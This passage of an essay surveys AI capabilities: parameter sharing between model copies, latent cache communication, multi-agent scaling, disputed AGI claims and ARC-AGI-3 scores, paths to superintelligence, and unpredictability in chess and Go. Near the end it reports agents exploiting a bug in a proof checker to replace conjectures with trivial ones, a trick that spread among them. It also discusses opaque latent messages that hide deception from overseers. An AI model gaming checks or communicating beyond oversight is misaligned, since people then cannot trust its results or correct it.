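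The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or trip. He said that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight" (quoted in New Savanna, 2024). His objection matters for robotics but not much for communication, because people can't use those signals to tell each other anything.

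### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that digital models are far better than people at sharing what they learn. When a person learns something, the connections in her brain change. Nobody could transfer those changes to another brain, because no two brains are wired alike. To teach someone else, she has to put what she knows into words, and her listener has to work out what to learn from them. Copies of a digital model have the same parameters in the same places, so they can share changes to those parameters directly.

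Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each process a different batch of text. Each copy calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change in error if the parameter increases slightly. All the copies then make the same update:

θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Here θ stands for the parameters, g₁ to g₁₀₀₀ for the gradients, and η for a small step size. If one parameter is 0.500, and half the copies compute a change of +0.02 while the other half compute −0.01, the average change is +0.005 and every copy sets the parameter to 0.505. The result is the same as if a single copy had processed all 1,000 batches before updating, so each copy learns from text it never received. Developers routinely train large models this way.

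Copies can also train separately for a while and then average their parameters, provided they started from the same values and have not drifted too far apart. If two networks started from different random values, the same parameter usually has a different function in each, so their average is typically useless.

Hinton's argument applies mainly to training. Once a model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed, so thousands of copies can talk to customers without learning anything lasting from each other.

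### Twenty seconds or 6,500 years

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits. A fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can send a complete copy in 20 seconds. A person reading out that many bits at 39 bits a second, without a break, would need about 6,500 years.

This comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage because the number of bits in a model's parameters doesn't measure how much knowledge they contain. A file of random numbers can be just as large and contain none. Parameters also store far less information than the space they occupy could hold, as the experiments with random strings showed for small models. If the receiver is an earlier version of the same model, copying the whole model mostly transmits what the receiver already has.

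A fairer comparison would count only new information. The LoRA adapter described earlier could hold 20 million bits. Transmitting them at the rate of speech would take 142 hours, or about 18 eight-hour working days, instead of 6,500 years. Even this comparison treats a bit of speech as equal to a bit in the adapter. A sentence contains few bits, but it can save an expert months of work because the expert can combine it with everything they already know. For example, a number theorist might learn from one sentence which of two methods won't work.

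People can also share information with many others at once, through books and broadcasts. But each reader still needs time to read the book, whereas a copied model needs no time to study.

### Passing internal states instead of words

Models can also exchange more than words while they are working. For each token, a language model calculates lists of numbers called keys and values in every layer of its network, and stores them in what is called the KV cache. It uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to retrieve information about them. *Agent Primitives* (2026) points out that a model calculates its next token from this cache alone. Another copy of the model that receives the cache can therefore continue as if it had processed the text itself.

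Text loses information because the model has to choose one token at a time. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, a message containing only "Paris" leaves out this uncertainty. One early method, CIPHER, instead passes on an average of the numerical representations of all possible tokens, weighted by probability, according to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). Later methods pass on the network's internal states or the KV cache.

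*KVMARK* (2026) reports that one of these, LatentMAS, has consistently improved accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and programming tasks compared with exchanging text, with no additional training. It works between agents running on the same model. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need a translation step because their caches differ in structure and in what the numbers represent.

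Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, built a 13-megabyte translator for this purpose. In early experiments where the two models had different information, their method raised the number of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and was 8.5 times as fast as text. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, blended the two caches without a trained translator. Accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than when the receiving model worked alone, but this doesn't show that caches work better than text messages. The receiving model also started its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

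These improvements are useful but tiny compared with the increase in bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Most of the additional bits evidently make little difference to the answer.

Another, more practical reason to keep using text is that people can read it. Nobody can tell by reading a KV cache whether one agent has misled another or somebody has altered the message on the way. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden watermark to reveal such alterations, but it would not show what the agents are telling each other. As of August 2026, agents in commercial use still coordinated only in ordinary language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026).

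### When more agents help

Groups of agents can already be very large. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted over 70,000 messages and files among some 1,200 agents. A group of 1,200 has 719,400 possible pairs, so the agents could easily put more effort into communicating than into the task. Software companies have known about the human version of this problem since 1975, when Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later.

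*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their results. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows a single agent's average success rate, and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did.

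| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Teams did better at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combines the results. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used up its budget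 on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a rule of thumb at best, because the statistical effect behind it became uncertain once they accounted for all their results coming from only six benchmarks.

The amount of communication grew faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns T that a team of n agents needed:

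T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. Since the computing budget was fixed, each agent in a larger team had less left for its own work. A large team with a bigger budget could do better than these experiments suggest. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

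Mistakes can also spread through a team. Agents that worked separately failed 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a single agent, because their results went into the final answer unchecked. Teams that used a coordinator or a debate made 23 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, so communication caught enough mistakes to justify its overhead.

### Copies make the same mistakes

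Checking works best when the checker makes different mistakes from the worker. This is a weakness of the identical copies in Hinton's argument. They can share everything they learn because they have the same parameters, but for the same reason they tend to get the same things wrong. If every pair of agents has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth only this many independent ones:

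n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to fewer than two. The errors of a committee of people with different training and experience may be much less correlated, although people can also share prejudices.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The effect is named after the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. In some cases the estimate shows a ceiling beyond which more agents add nothing. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found diminishing returns in teams whose agents all used the same model. They traced the losses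 to coordination, not just to the difficulty of reading long conversations.

Organising the team better can raise the limit. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, describes ScaleMAS, in which agents coordinate through a shared medium instead of through a central coordinator or messages to each other. The design aims to keep each agent's reading from growing with the team, and to stop unreliable work from obscuring useful results. With the same amount of computing, ScaleMAS outperformed debating teams and teams with a coordinator. Its results improved on all four tasks up to eight agents, and it continued to benefit from larger teams of up to 128. This is encouraging for researchers who see large collectives of agents as a route to superintelligence, but four tasks are too few to show that the method works generally.

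## From separate advantages to general intelligence: the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

So far, the advantages over people have belonged to different systems. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and Waymo's software drives taxis, but neither does both. In September 2026 two of the most prominent people in the industry claimed that a single system, GPT-6 Astra, had become generally intelligent. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

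AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Both also have a lot to gain if customers believe them. Brockman had been more cautious at the launch on 3 September, when he said people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and that "it might be about this model", quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

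### Older definitions and tests

In its Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this standard, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

The published results suggest that it doesn't. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and Astra 72.6. Astra was also faster, at about 40 minutes a task instead of 75. But it scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Unless people would also do badly at these workflows, Astra is unlikely to outperform them at most office work, let alone nursing or plumbing.

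The AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's record with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It concluded that none is generally accepted. Some tests require a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For the first two tests in its table, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. These are Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design.

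The comparison also includes driving, where the evidence is about Waymo's cars. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes problem came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and Astra formalised and checked the proof. Claims about Astra should rest on evidence from Astra itself rather than on the combined achievements of different AI systems.

In a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties separately: perception, generation of speech or other output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The results form a profile of how the system compares with adults on each. The framework came out before Astra, and good tests for several of the faculties still had to be built.

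### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* gives a system a single score out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten domains, and defines an AGI as a system that scores 100. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human ability tests.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
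| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would have added nothing to its total. That limit is reasonable for a definition based on a well-educated adult, but it means the score can't measure how far a system exceeds people. Although GPT-5 writes faster than anyone can type, it got only 3 out of 10 for speed. It earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for the other seven tests, which include reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse.

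The total also hides gaps. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90. If the missing domain were memory storage, the system would have a kind of amnesia, as *A Definition of AGI* itself points out. One alternative is to replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the shares of full marks in the ten domains, the two formulas are:

ordinary average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

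geometric mean = (x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore both score zero, which hides two years of obvious progress. If a slightly more generous examiner had given GPT-5 one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 49 per cent, but its ordinary average only from 57 to 58 per cent.

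One of the formulas in between averages the square roots of the ten shares and squares the result. This gives the system with one empty domain 81 per cent, GPT-5 49 and GPT-4 15. In 2025 Fares Fourati proposed combining a range of such formulas, including some that penalise gaps severely, and arrived at about 24 per cent for GPT-5. The right formula depends on how well one ability can substitute for another, which the choice of average cannot settle. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that other weightings could be reasonable and recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

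In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model had an official total. Newer models would certainly gain points for vision and reasoning. But without long-term memory storage, Astra could score at most 90, even if it were perfect at everything else.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence about Astra concerns on-the-spot reasoning. It comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each game therefore starts with no stated rules or goal, and the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win.

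People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent. If the model needs 100, it scores 1 per cent, so a model that tries everything at random scores almost nothing. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, it compared models with the second-best of ten first-time human players, and no leading model reached 1 per cent.

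In July GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8 per cent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this scandalously bad because it was far below what ordinary people achieve, but also scandalously good because it was about 18 times the previous GPT model's score. OpenAI was puzzled that the model could not get through games that members of the public found manageable, since it credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

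On 3 September Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test and 99.9 per cent in another version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote notes in a shorthand it had invented for each game, such as "retract10 to2", an instruction for moving one of the game's coloured mechanisms. In the non-standard version, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

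### 62.7 or 99.9 per cent

The two scores came from the same model in different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed older material when the record became too long. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

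| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Since there was so little hidden reasoning to preserve, much of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

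Live Science reports complaints that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, and calls the adapter proprietary. The complaint about prompt optimisation seems too strong for this test, because the adapter contains nothing about the games. Some harnesses do, in effect, contain a solution. With a harness that researchers had built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet considers settings fair if a company did not develop them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said this in July about the same two features, which OpenAI had by then tried on GPT-5.6 Sol.

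The adapter also better matches the conditions under which people played, because they could remember their earlier moves. People would have done worse without those memories, but no one has measured how much worse, so the 62.7 per cent has no proper human counterpart. The 62.7 per cent is still the better figure for comparing models from different companies. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, though the lower score came from the standard harness. OpenAI's own test in July gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3 per cent with hidden reasoning preserved. Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in either harness, but the improvement was smaller than the headlines implied.

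Efficiency in actions is also different from efficiency in cost. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or $139 per game even if it covered all 135 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Astra's result is still strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen, because Astra had to work out the rules of each game as it played.

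### Scores since September

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 100 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it used the adapter.

Smaller models show how specific the skill is. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, two earlier puzzle tests without interaction, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who had seen only the first two results might have concluded that it was good at new problems in general.

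Despite a perfect score at games, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional assignments with many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in a test of financial analysis on real spreadsheets, the model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five of its attempts. An employer who can't check every figure would care most about this consistency.

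### Covering a weakness with a strength

A system with such gaps can still do a great deal if its strengths compensate for them. Astra excels at programming, and in another test by ARC Prize it could write and run code while playing. It built a small set of tools for each game, which did much of the work of tracking positions and planning ahead. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for predicting where the guards would walk. A fourth program compared these predictions with what happened on screen.

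A team of agents can do something similar. In May 2026, when the best models on their own scored barely above 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a system called DreamTeam scored a reported 38.1 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes it as six agents with fixed roles that shared files and built a working model of each game in code. This is weaker evidence than Astra's result, because DreamTeam's developers reported the score themselves and public games are easier to prepare for than secret ones.

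*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create an illusion of generality. Its main example is using a huge context window in place of long-term memory, which becomes expensive and eventually fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. The warning is justified for anyone who wants to predict how a system will cope with a new job. But people also use diaries, calculators and colleagues to cover their weaknesses, and nobody calls their competence an illusion. In practice, a workaround has to keep working as the task gets longer. The notes and retrieval systems described earlier are still a poor replacement for learning from experience.

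### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could greatly surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a year's thinking would take 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees, which would not invent algebra even if a million of them worked on it at much greater speed.

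Most of the advantages in the earlier cases are of the first two kinds. AI lost its lead over the coached debaters once it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, and Claude's August result on the zeta function relied on many copies working at once. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to an advantage in quality, because the score counts actions and ignores time, so neither speed nor extra copies would raise it directly. But untrained people can win the games Astra played, so its result falls far short of what Bostrom meant.

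Speed and copying would be powerful even without better thinking. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast they could grow. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms achieve the same result with a third of the computing:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase a year. A decade of such growth would multiply effective computing by ten billion, enough to replace each copy running today with more than one for every living person. They expect the computing cost of a given piece of work to fall to a quarter or less each year, even if spending stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $244,000 in six years and $954 in ten. Almost anyone could afford a search like the one that led to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

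These figures extend a trend of about ten years by another ten, and small errors compound. If costs fell only threefold a year, the same job would still cost almost $17,000 after ten years. More importantly, copying multiplies only the skills a system already has, so if a model can't remember last week's work, a million copies of it can't either.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI could advance from the human level to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing, data and models. They could find a fundamentally different method. Large numbers of human-level agents could form organisations that achieve more than any human institution. Finally, AI systems could speed up AI research and so improve their successors. Progress on one route can help the others, and all four could proceed at once.

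The first route is the easiest to forecast, because there are years of data on how performance rises with computing. But more computing helps only so much without a better way to search. A chess program that tried every sequence of moves would run out of time long before it played well, and the best programs are strong because they skip unpromising moves. The third route faces the coordination problems described in the previous section, although Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of fast human-level agents would amount to a superintelligence.

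The fourth route matters most for how fast AI could advance. Its obvious form is better code and chip designs. Genewein and colleagues add that systems can produce proofs, tools and solved problems that become training data for the next generation, and that groups of agents can divide the work and reinvest the resources they save.

Suppose an AI system's ability doubles in one year. If every further doubling also takes a year, growth is exponential. If each doubling instead makes research so much faster that the next takes half as long, the total time for all the doublings is:

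1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

Ability would become infinite after two years, which is impossible, so something must slow the process. Nobody knows whether the slowdown would come just above the human level or far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles and ways around them.

| Obstacle | What could go wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training material runs out | Simulations and data that models generate |
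| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI and more efficient models |
| Method | Large pretrained networks aren't enough | Additions to the method, or a new one |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Automated researchers |
| Concepts | Models can't form ideas that people lack | Learning directly from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation | Tests can't keep up with superhuman systems | AI that helps to build tests and check results |
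| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

What could help with the last obstacle is, of course, welcome only to those who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

Artificial researchers may make the growing difficulty of research less of an obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training 18 times as many people takes decades. With effective computing growing tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers that can be run at the same cost would grow 18-fold in about 15 months. This applies only to the thinking part of research, because someone or something still has to carry out the experiments.

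The conceptual obstacle is more fundamental. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment. No single person got from medieval physics to relativity either. But the intuition fits the record in mathematics described earlier.

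Evaluation has already failed in a recent experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A system that learned from those scores would have got better at cheating instead of mathematics.

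### Where the weakest ability sets the limit

The opposing case is that strengths can't compensate for every weakness. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. Suppose a job requires ten abilities in sequence, and a system is 99 per cent reliable at nine of them and 50 per cent reliable at the tenth. If the failures are independent, it completes the job 46 per cent of the time. Making the nine strong abilities perfect would raise this only to 50 per cent, whereas raising the weak one to 99 per cent would bring it to 90 per cent.

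The same applies to speed. If AI can do a share f of a project s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI can't speed up limits how much sooner the whole project can finish. If AI does 90 per cent of the work a million times as fast, the project finishes only about ten times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, it finishes about a hundred times as fast. For a drug that needs one year of design and nine years of trials, instant design saves only one year. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about science in general, because faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip the experiment.

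Both arguments hold only if the weak step is unavoidable, and on ARC-AGI-3 it was avoidable. Astra scored only 62.7 per cent because of poor memory between moves, and a general-purpose fix raised its score to nearly 100. This result supports the engine comparison, because one weak part had been wasting most of the model's reasoning ability. It also suggests that some weak parts are easy to replace. No one has found such a quick fix for learning a job over months or handling fragile objects in a kitchen, despite years of effort and a large financial incentive.

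According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell objects that researchers lack adequate methods for assessing machine cognition, and argues that this matters because such assessments determine what people can trust AI to do. Astra's games are a better test than most because they were new to it and its notes give some idea of how it solved them. But they all have the same format, so they can't show whether the ability extends to a hospital ward, where the rules are unclear and some mistakes are irreversible.

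In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell criticised two assumptions behind many predictions of AGI: that success at a narrow task is a step on a continuous path to general intelligence, and that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. AI has advanced enormously since then, and the gap between narrow and general systems looks smaller, but her second criticism remains just as relevant.

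### Alexandr Wang's argument

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued almost the reverse on 22 November 2026. He wrote that the remaining gaps before AI greatly surpasses people in every field "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also warned against handing society over to AI and doubted that people could control a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

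Wang's reasoning starts with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang regards its hardest problems as far more intellectually demanding than the daily work of most engineers and business people. AI solved such problems in December 2024. Wang argues that it lacked the context and practical knowledge for ordinary work, and that two years of progress on those made it useful for programming and many other tasks. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most demanding problem people have ever devised. AI should soon be able to automate AI research, which is "much less intellectually demanding", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

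Astra's two scores are good evidence for part of this. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what Wang calls plumbing. Someone who had seen only the standard result would have underestimated how well the model could reason.

But Wang ranks tasks by how hard people find them, which Mitchell warned against. In March 2026, more than a year after AI had mastered the competition problems, the best models scored below 1 per cent on games that untrained members of the public could solve. That could not have happened if difficulty for people were a reliable guide to difficulty for AI. Most research also lacks the automatic checking that helped with the Riemann hypothesis. An AI researcher has to choose which of a hundred ideas to test with an expensive experiment, and may wait weeks to find out whether the choice was right.

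The remaining items on Wang's list also matter. Experimentation is the slow step that, by Amdahl's formula, limits how much the whole project can speed up. Know-how is mostly what people pick up on the job, and *A Definition of AGI* counts the ability to learn this way as part of intelligence, under memory storage. If a new employee were brilliant at mathematics but had to relearn the business every morning, it would matter little to her employer whether Wang called the problem a lack of intelligence or of know-how.

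## Predicting a system that plays better than you: chess and Go programs

Wang's doubt about controlling a far more capable system raises the older question of whether people could foresee what such a system would do. Nobody can test this on a machine that is better than people at everything. But chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten, so board games provide a good deal of evidence.

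### The argument from Vinge and Yudkowsky

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first met the problem in his fiction. He planned a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the idea to history. He wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and that people would have to discard their existing models once machines surpassed them.

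The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a more exact argument about games. One of his standard examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player, in any position, could play just as well by making the predicted moves.
2. A weaker player can't play just as well.
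3. Therefore a weaker player can't predict every move of a better player.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a weaker player will fail to predict some of a stronger player's moves. A beginner can still predict many of Deep Blue's moves. For example, if a bishop takes Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can safely take the bishop back, it almost certainly will. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* further limits the argument to games too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without help from a machine.

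### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

People can often predict who will win much better than they can predict how. Chess players have Elo ratings, which give a forecast of the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. If D is 800, the expected score is 1/1.01, or 99 per cent.

Suppose a spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves with probability 0.6, and the guesses are independent. The chance of getting forty in a row right is 0.6 to the fortieth power, or about one in a billion. If the rating gap grows to 1,200 points and the spectator's chance per move drops to 0.5, the stronger player's expected score rises to 99.9 per cent, while the chance of forty correct guesses falls to about one in a trillion. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a more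 capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of the outcome they lead to.

The spectator's uncertainty about Deep Blue differs from uncertainty about a random process. A hypothetical program called RandomBlue picks each move at random, using exactly the probabilities the spectator would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast for the game is different. If each of RandomBlue's moves has a one in twenty chance of being a serious blunder, it has only a 13 per cent chance of getting through forty moves without one. A move the spectator thought unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move probably has a strength the spectator missed.

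### Move 37

The best-known example of such a move comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, took it for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. He suggested a more normal move that would have supported a nearby group of black stones. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, said the move "goes against all conventional teaching" (quoted by Google Arts & Culture). AlphaGo won the game to lead 2–0 (Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016)).

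Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would have chosen move 37. AlphaGo could estimate this because part of it had learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, and that part predicted strong players' moves correctly 57 per cent of the time. So exact moves are hard to predict even when the players are human, and being unpredictable does not make a player better.

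The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also less remarkable than it sounds. A Go position early in the game has more than 300 legal moves. If 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a person will play one of the 200 about 2 per cent of the time. Most such moves are bad. Move 37 was special because it was both rare and good, and Lee also played a rare, good move in the fourth game. Google gave his move 78 the same odds, and it won him the game.

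Lee had expected to win easily, but he lost the match 4–1. Google wrote that this surprised everyone, including its own team. The result is supposed to be the predictable part, but the Elo formula works only when both players have reliable ratings, and AlphaGo had played very few public games. A system that doesn't exist yet has played none, which is one reason predicting the abilities of future systems is a separate problem.

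### Options that nobody can list

More generally, Yudkowsky (2015, *Cognitive uncontainability*) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable for people if they can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do.

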